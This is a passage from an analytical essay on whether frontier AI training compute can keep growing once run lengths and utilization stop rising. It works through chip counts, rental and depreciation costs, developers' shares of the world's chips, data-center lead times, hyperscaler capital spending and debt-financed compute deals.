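A developer can stay on the old trend by adding chips faster. If each chip's speed improves as before, the number of chips has to grow 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6x a year instead of 1.7x. A developer starting with 100,000 chips would need about 4.5 million after four years, compared with about 800,000 at the old rate.

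Including utilization, which grows about 1.1x a year, makes the drop a little larger. The product of all the rates is then 4.0x a year. If duration and utilization both stop rising, growth falls from 4.0x to 2.4x a year, and compute is 8x below trend after four years. Staying on trend would require the number of chips to grow 2.8x a year. But the utilization trend is very uncertain, so the figures without it are safer.

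The new growth rate could also be higher than 2.38x. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* looks only at large language models since 2020, whose training compute grew 4.8x a year. To remove the effect of changing run lengths, it calculates how much compute each model's hardware could have supplied in exactly one year. That figure grew 3.2x a year. The estimate comes from 19 models, and its 90 percent interval of 2.3x to 4.3x includes 2.38x. The analysis also mentions growth of about 2.4x in the computing power used for frontier training, but doesn't explain why this differs from 3.2x.

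Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, get a similar result with a different method. They divided the compute of the largest runs by their durations, assuming 40 percent utilization, and found that the computing speed those runs needed grew 3.4x a year. For some models, they estimated the duration from the trend. At 3.2x or 3.4x a year, compute would still grow quickly after the ceiling, but much more slowly than the 4.8x or 5x a year of recent language models.

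Compute grew 4.3x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3 without longer runs, because for about two years developers made up for the missing growth with more and faster hardware. The fall to 2.38x therefore assumes that developers don't respond to the ceiling. A comparison of two models can't show how long developers could keep compensating with hardware.

### What the extra compute costs

Longer runs and higher utilization differ greatly in cost. For a developer that rents its chips, the bill is the number of chips multiplied by the hours and the price per chip-hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use an equivalent formula that starts from training compute:

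cost = C ÷ (P × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Overall utilization would be a more accurate divisor than MFU, because a developer also pays for hours lost to failures. Duration doesn't appear separately in the formula because only total chip-hours affect the bill. Running all the same chips for twice as long doubles both C and the bill. Doubling utilization also doubles C, but the bill stays the same because the divisor doubles too.

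| Way to double training compute | Rental bill | Additional chips |
|---|---|---|
| Double the duration | Doubles | None |
| Double the number of chips | Doubles | As many again |
| Double the utilization | Stays the same | None |

H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to an index of actual transactions reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, renting 100,000 chips would cost about $600 million for three months and $1.8 billion for nine. At the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, nine months would cost $2.3 billion. Raising utilization from 40 to 50 percent would increase the compute by a quarter without increasing the rent.

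Higher utilization takes engineering work, and probably some chip time for tests, but the savings can pay for many engineers. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour. For a run of that cost, raising utilization from 40 to 50 percent would save $98 million on the same training. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* puts the median pay of research and development staff at $330,000 a year, so the savings would pay about 300 people for a year.

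Busier chips may also use more electricity, which raises costs for a developer that pays its own power bill. In the Grok 4 estimate, the chips drew about three-quarters of their maximum power and the run used 310 gigawatt-hours. Even if better utilization had pushed the chips to full power for the same number of hours, the extra electricity would have cost about $13 million at a price in the middle of Epoch AI's range, or less than 3 percent of the total cost.

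### Using chips that the developer already owns

A developer that owns its chips can train for longer without buying more, but the chips lose value during the run. A nine-month run uses up about 21 percent of their starting value, compared with about 8 percent for a three-month run. The longer run costs slightly less than three times as much because the chips have less value left to lose in the later months. Epoch AI did a similar calculation for Grok 4, with electricity added, and got the same $490 million as with the rental method.

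When a developer is deciding how to scale up training, a longer run looks much cheaper than a larger cluster. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, while depreciation and electricity during the run cost about $40 million. Doubling either the length of the run or the number of chips would have added roughly another $40 million to the cost of the run, but to double the chips, OpenAI or its cloud provider would first have needed another $800 million of hardware.

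The bigger drawback of a longer run is that it keeps the chips from doing other work. In a year, a cluster can complete four three-month runs, or one nine-month run and one three-month run. Both schedules perform the same total number of operations, but the second puts more of them into a single model. Higher utilization increases the total, so a developer can train a larger model without giving up other work.

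Most of that other work is research. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, compared with 12.3 percent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent for its rival MiniMax. If OpenAI had tripled the length of all its final runs within the same budget, their share would have risen to 29 percent, and the rest of its research would have lost about a fifth of its funding. To do the same, MiniMax would have had to cut its other research by more than half.

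The displaced work might involve fewer operations than you would expect from its cost, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Denain and Wu mention waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging. Moving chips from experiments to a final run could therefore raise a company's average utilization. But developers use experiments to find better algorithms, so a company that gives them up to get more operations from a longer run may get less out of each operation later.

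Serving customers is the other use that competes for chips. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and the company estimated that serving customers took less than a third. Anthropic could therefore lengthen its runs considerably without taking chips from customers, if it accepted fewer experiments or fewer separate models. Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that frontier developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips.

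### Longer runs in the cost data

Pilz and colleagues find that training costs have grown faster than the cost of the machines, as expected if longer runs cost more. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9x a year from 2019 to 2025, while *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* reports 2.4x a year for training. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to longer runs, which use the same machine for more hours, and to rising staff costs.

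The gap is 2.4 ÷ 1.9, or 1.26x a year. Longer runs could explain all of it, because Pilz and colleagues estimate that run length grows 1.4x a year. Staff costs probably explain none of it, since the 2.4x figure covers only hardware and energy. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates staff costs separately, for just four models.

Even so, the gap is weak evidence. The two growth rates cover different years and different machines. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* also finds that the purchase price of the hardware used for frontier models grew 2.5x a year, slightly faster than the cost of training. With runs getting 1.2x longer each year in that data, the purchase price should have grown only about 2x a year. This mismatch, which the paper attributes to different models appearing in each estimate, is as large as the gap that Pilz and colleagues set out to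 explain. The claim that a longer run costs more doesn't depend on these trends, though, because running the same chips for longer uses more chip-hours.

Longer runs cost more, so a limit on run length also slows the growth in cost. Money that would have paid for a tenth month can instead pay for more chips during the first nine. If the rent for chips stays constant, that money buys the same number of operations, but the developer needs more chips at the same time.

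### If the ceilings move

The nine-month limit depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve, and it could be much too low or too high. The next table compares different limits, including the shortest and longest that Sevilla and colleagues calculated across their scenarios. Each case starts from a three-month run at 40 percent utilization and ends at 50 percent utilization.

| Duration limit | Gain in compute | Years of growth at 4.2x |
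|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months (half) | 1.9x | 0.4 |
| 6.5 months (shortest scenario) | 2.7x | 0.7 |
| 9 months | 3.75x | 0.9 |
| 18 months (double) | 7.5x | 1.4 |
| 3.6 years (longest scenario) | 18x | 2.0 |

Each doubling of the limit adds less than six months of growth. Even a limit of 3.6 years, which assumes that only chips improve, would be worth only two years of growth at the recent pace. Epoch AI found something similar when estimating the date at which run length would stop contributing to the growth of language models' compute. Raising the limit from one year to three moved that date from 2029 to 2031.

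Raising the ceiling on run length once therefore only postpones the slowdown. For longer runs to keep adding 1.53x a year, the ceiling would also have to rise 1.53x every year. In the waiting model, that happens only if the combined progress of chips and algorithms keeps slowing, from about 4x a year now to only 1.3x a year four years from now. That is slower than chips alone improve today. Runs would last almost four years by then. Training compute might still be growing quickly, but developers could expect little improvement from anything else.

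The ceiling would halve only if chips and algorithms improved about 16x a year instead of 4x. Progress that fast would far outweigh the lost operations, so the lower ceiling matters less to people interested in what models can do than to those who track the number of operations, such as a regulator with a compute threshold.

Utilization has a firmer ceiling, because going from 50 to 100 percent would only double compute. It could also fall. A developer that lengthened its runs from three months to nine and raised utilization from 40 to 50 percent would gain 3.75x. But if it kept that 50 percent only in pre-training and spent half the chip time of the longer run on reinforcement learning at 4 percent, average utilization would drop to 27 percent and the gain would be 2.0x, or about six months of growth.

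## Whether more chips and more money can carry the growth

Once runs stop getting longer and utilization stops rising, training compute can grow only through more chips or a higher peak speed per chip. In Epoch AI's breakdown of frontier models, the number of chips grew 1.69x a year and peak speed 1.41x. At those rates, more chips would supply 60 percent of the growth on a log scale, and faster chips 40 percent.

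Given the ranges around the two rates, more chips could supply between about half and two-thirds of the growth. Pilz and colleagues, who studied supercomputers instead of models, found an even split. From 2019 to 2025, the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6x a year, and so did 16-bit speed per chip. To keep up the old pace, a developer would need 2.6x as many chips each year, and these would supply 73 percent of the growth.

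Faster chips therefore look like a large exception to the claim that growth must come almost entirely from more chips and more money, but they also cost more.

### Paying for speed

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of the leading supercomputers rose 1.9x a year. The number of chips rose only 1.6x a year, so the cost per chip rose about 1.2x. Total performance grew 2.5x a year, so performance per dollar grew 1.3x. The 1.6x yearly gain in speed per chip is therefore the product of about 1.2x from spending more on each chip and 1.3x from better performance per dollar.

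Summit, the US government machine that was the leading supercomputer in 2019, had 27,648 chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, or $7,000 per chip including supporting hardware. xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. Each Colossus chip was about eight times as fast as a Summit chip but cost about five times as much. This comparison may exaggerate the rise in price because governments often get larger discounts, and the cost estimates are rough.

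Splitting the growth into spending and price-performance better shows how much of it depends on money. The table assumes that price-performance improves 1.35x a year and that run length and utilization stay constant.

| Growth in training compute | Required growth in spending | Share of growth from spending | Share from price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.38x a year (past growth in chips and speed) | 1.8x | 65% | 35% |
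| 3.65x a year (the old pace, with longer runs) | 2.7x | 77% | 23% |
| 5x a year (recent language models) | 3.7x | 81% | 19% |

If training compute grows 2.4x a year, a third of that growth would come from better price-performance and need no extra spending, so it is too strong to say that growth depends "almost entirely" on spending more. That claim is closer to the truth at 5x a year. If price-performance improves 1.49x a year, as it did for buyers from 2023 to 2025, its share of the growth rises to 46 percent at 2.4x a year and 25 percent at 5x.

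### One run's share of the chips

A developer can also put more chips into a run without buying any, by taking them from other work. The combined peak speed of the chips in a run can be written as

N × P = K × d × r

Here K is the combined peak speed of all the world's working AI chips, d is the share that the developer uses, and r is the share of the developer's chips used for the run. K can keep growing, but d and r cannot exceed 1, so they are bounded factors like duration and utilization.

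Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used chips equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI gave 10 percent of them to one run for 90 days, at Llama 3.1 405B's overall utilization of 0.36, the run would use 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4. With 50 percent of the chips, it would use 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This 5x gain equals 1.1 years of growth at 4.2x a year. OpenAI could not repeat it, because going from 50 to 100 percent would only double the compute. If a developer raised the share of chips in one run only fast enough to replace the 1.53x a year that longer runs used to add, going from 10 to 50 percent would take 3.8 years.

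Whether a developer has 5x to gain depends on the share it uses now, which companies don't publish. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. They didn't count the chips needed for experiments beforehand. They also credited each machine with its highest speed in any number format, so a developer training in 16-bit arithmetic on H100s would have had room for a run only five times as large. The largest machine and the largest run also may not have belonged to the same company.

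The gap between the largest runs and the machines has barely narrowed. The speed that the largest runs needed grew 3.4x a year, compared with 3.0x for the speed of the machines, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, closing a tenfold gap would take 18 years.

Spending data suggest less room to enlarge final runs. Denain and Wu attribute 9.6 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research compute spending to final runs, but a run doesn't last all year. If spending had been steady and all of the final runs had fallen in the same three months, they would have taken about 38 percent of the research chips during that time. OpenAI could then have made them at most 2.6 times as large without using the chips that served its users.

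The developer's share of the world's chips, d, has more room to rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably under half. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open models, and other kinds of AI, such as social media recommendation systems.

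OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share of the world's computing power. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies together start with 20 percent of the total and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

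In a 2024 study of limits to scaling, Epoch AI guessed that the largest company could hold about 33 percent of US capacity in AI data centers and devote up to 80 percent of that to one run, or 26 percent of US capacity. At the end of 2025, a tenth of OpenAI's chips was about 1.1 percent of the world's working total of roughly 16 million H100-equivalents. Going from 1.1 to 26 percent would be a 24x gain, equal to 2.2 years of growth at 4.2x a year. That is a generous upper limit, because it applies a guess about the United States to the whole world.

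### Experiments and users

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between R&D and serving users. A training run that used half of its chips would therefore stop every experiment for three months, unless OpenAI also diverted chips from serving users. In the 5x example, r is already close to its practical limit.

User demand makes it harder to free up chips for training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record investment wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand, partly because some of the money went to leases and power contracts for later years.

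Chips have also become better at serving users. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks with tools, grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. Developers could in principle serve the same users with fewer chips and use the rest for training. But if demand keeps growing faster than this capacity, they will need those chips to serve users.

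xAI's decisions in 2026 suggest that training doesn't always win. The company, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its first data center, Colossus 1, and part of its second for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, nearly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. The deal raised Anthropic's share of the world's chips and lowered xAI's without adding any. A developer that can earn this much from its chips has to expect a lot from a larger run to keep them for itself, so doubling or tripling r seems more realistic than a fivefold rise.

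### Runs spread over several sites

A run that uses a large share of a developer's chips may not fit in one data center. The largest AI data center in November 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI had expected it to reach the computing power of 1.1 million H100s in July. At Llama's utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, all of Colossus 2 could complete about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

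If the largest training runs had kept growing 4.2x a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, they would reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. A run that size would occupy all of Colossus 2 for nearly four months, and xAI shares the site with Anthropic. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would shorten the run, but a developer that wants to stay on the trend will still soon need a bigger site, a longer run or several sites at once.

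Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google trained Gemini 1.0, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, on several supercomputers in different places. But in its work on data centers, Epoch AI says that clusters linking several campuses are uncommon and have been demonstrated only below the scale of frontier runs. In its 2024 study, it expected the connections between sites to be a smaller obstacle than electricity. Links of 4 million to 20 million gigabits a second, in line with trends at existing data centers, would support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

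Limited power at any one site is a good reason to split a training run across several, and a shorter run needs more power at once for the same compute. The 2024 study estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts (GW), assuming that runs would by then last three times as long as Llama's. If runs stay as long as Llama's, the same calculation gives about 17 GW. The study estimated that 2 to 5 GW was feasible for a single campus by 2030. For the best-supplied company, its central estimate was about 8 GW spread across the country, with a range of 2 to 45 GW.

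### The supply in late 2026

Without longer runs, the computing power of the chips in the largest run has to grow 3.65x a year to keep the old pace, or 5x a year to match the pace of recent language models. The table shows how fast several kinds of supply were growing in Epoch AI's latest estimates.

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x |
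| Computing power of the largest data center, since August 2024 | 3.3x |
| OpenAI's computing power, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | about 4x |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x |

Chip sales, the broadest measure, are growing almost exactly fast enough to support the slower pace of 2.4x a year. They grew about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

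Any growth in the largest runs beyond 2.5x a year has to come from the shares d and r. To keep compute growing 3.65x a year, the product of d and r must rise about 1.5x a year, so a 5x increase in that product would last 4.3 years. The same increase would last 3.1 years if compute grew 4.2x a year, and 2.3 years if it grew 5x a year. Taking a larger share of the world's chips can therefore make up for the slower growth in supply until roughly the end of the decade.

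The record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months, but that trend rests on ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until October 2027, when a new site should raise the record to 2 million H100-equivalents. Another should raise it to 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion would raise it to 3.7 million in January 2028. On that schedule, the record would grow only 2.2x a year from July 2026 to January 2028.

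The spending figures are the most favourable to continued growth. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. If a dollar buys 1.35x as much computing power each year, Anthropic's 4x annual growth in spending buys 5.4x growth in computing power, and OpenAI's 3x buys 4.1x. But chip rents rose about 30 percent in early 2026, so some of the extra money probably went to higher prices. The money also pays for experiments and for serving users, so the largest training runs may be growing more slowly than total spending.

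### Lead times

In a 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI argued that spending growth would soon slow. Investors don't know how much a larger model will earn, so they prefer to increase spending in steps, checking the results of each before paying for the next. For example, when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Larger projects also take longer to go from planning to deployment, so investors must wait longer between steps.

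| What the developer has to arrange | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

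From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It put OpenAI's compute in 2025 at over $15 billion and its growth at 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035, lowering average growth over the decade to about 1.5x a year.

The estimate of a year per tenfold increase is rough. Elsewhere in the same essay, Epoch AI puts it at eight months and calls four months plausible. The essay also lists ways to shorten the delay: developers can apply for permits before they have the money, governments can pay for large projects upfront, and better tests of what models can do might show investors the likely returns sooner.

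Colossus 1 is the best-known example of fast construction. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* reports that the company built it in 122 days after hearing that it would take 24 months, then doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Other builders have been slower but have still beaten the 2025 estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but a year later it projected that Hyperion would set the record in January 2028.

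### Forecasts from 2025 and what happened

Spending hasn't slowed yet either. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, a 3.1x increase compared with the 2.2x in the essay on lead times. In 2025, Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to predict the size of the leading supercomputer in later years, but their predictions for 2026 were also too low. The next table compares their predictions with Epoch AI's estimates for the largest data center, in H100-equivalents.

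| Date | Predicted in 2025 | Largest data center |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 500,000 | About 760,000 |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 1.1 million (projected) |
| June 2028 | 3 million | At least 3.7 million (projected) |

The comparison somewhat favors the data centers, because a company may not use a whole site as one supercomputer. The lead over the forecast also mostly disappears by mid-2027. Epoch AI expects about 15 months without a new record after Colossus 2, whereas earlier records lasted less than six months each. That gap could be an early effect of longer lead times or chance, since only a few companies build at this scale.

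Most of the extra growth up to 2026 seems to have come from spending more. Pilz and colleagues predicted that the leading machine of June 2026 would need 600 megawatts and $14 billion of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 GW of power and $35 billion in capital costs. Subtracting Pilz and colleagues' figure of $10 billion per gigawatt for the buildings leaves about $24 billion for hardware. The site had 1.4 times the predicted computing power at 1.7 times the predicted hardware cost.

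The longest lead times in the 2025 essay are for new chip factories, and they have hardly been tested. Epoch AI expected them to matter once a lab's investment reached about $300 billion. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year in late 2026. If that grew 4x a year, it would pass $300 billion in about a year and a half. A developer can build a data center in months, but TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, expected its Arizona factory to take about three years. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that customers were still asking for more.

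### If funding stops rising

If spending stopped growing, the computing power a developer could buy each year would increase only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4x a year, however quickly builders worked. A tenfold increase would take almost seven years, compared with less than two at 3.65x a year.

The largest cloud and internet companies, which own most of the chips, invested $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Analysts expected $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same each year until 2030. Forecasts that far ahead deserve little weight, but on those figures spending would reach its limit in 2027.

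Cash is also running short. Epoch AI found that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year, while cash from their operations was growing about 23 percent. The two trends met around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's investment had already exceeded its cash from operations. On current trends, Alphabet's would do so in early 2027, Meta's in the third quarter of that year and Microsoft's in the third quarter of 2028. All five companies are still profitable because they spread the cost of equipment over several years in their accounts. But to keep increasing investment at this rate, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds.

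The scale of the spending makes it hard to extend the trend by many years. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected total investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Once the leading labs use most of the world's chips, keeping their computing power growing 4x a year would require total investment to more than double every year, and to triple if chips become 1.3x more cost-effective a year. Tripling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

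### Debt and revenue

So far, lenders have been willing to fund AI compute before they see returns. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a plan Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. It traces nearly $50 billion in loans for the project, many of them arranged before Anthropic's revenue took off.

About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google's TPU chips. Lenders fund a company set up to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the loans. Broadcom, which sells the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. Lenders also lent about $15.2 billion for five data centers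 before construction began, and Google agreed to cover part of the rent if the tenant defaults.

These loans are strong evidence that investors won't wait for results between steps. Broadcom and two investment firms want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of computing capacity through 2028. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, that would cost about $640 billion. But borrowing only moves the risk to lenders and suppliers, and Broadcom can't guarantee unlimited amounts. The developers still have to earn enough to make the payments.

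Their revenue has grown fast enough to make that plausible. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic alone had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, or about $16 billion a quarter, which is enough to cover the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated relative to OpenAI's because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

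You and Bye are less sure that such growth can last. Much of the jump in 2026 came from coding agents, and demand for them could level off, just as OpenAI's growth slowed after the first rush to ChatGPT. Even if revenue only tripled each year, it would equal the current world economy in about six years. Either revenue growth slows before then, or AI changes the economy so much that present spending limits no longer matter much.

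If spending levels off, growth in computing power will slow to 1.4x a year only gradually, because companies add each year's purchases to the chips they already have. Suppose yearly additions of computing power have been growing 2.5x a year. If spending then stays constant, price-performance improves 1.35x a year and no chips are retired, the total stock would grow 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third, with growth eventually approaching 1.35x. A slump could also force chip makers to cut prices. Halving them would double the computing power each dollar buys, a one-time gain equal to about two years of growth at 1.4x.

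Growth could also fall below 1.4x. Chip makers pay for research out of their sales, and each better chip may cost more to design. If their sales stopped rising, price-performance might improve more slowly, which would shrink the part of the growth that doesn't depend on extra spending.
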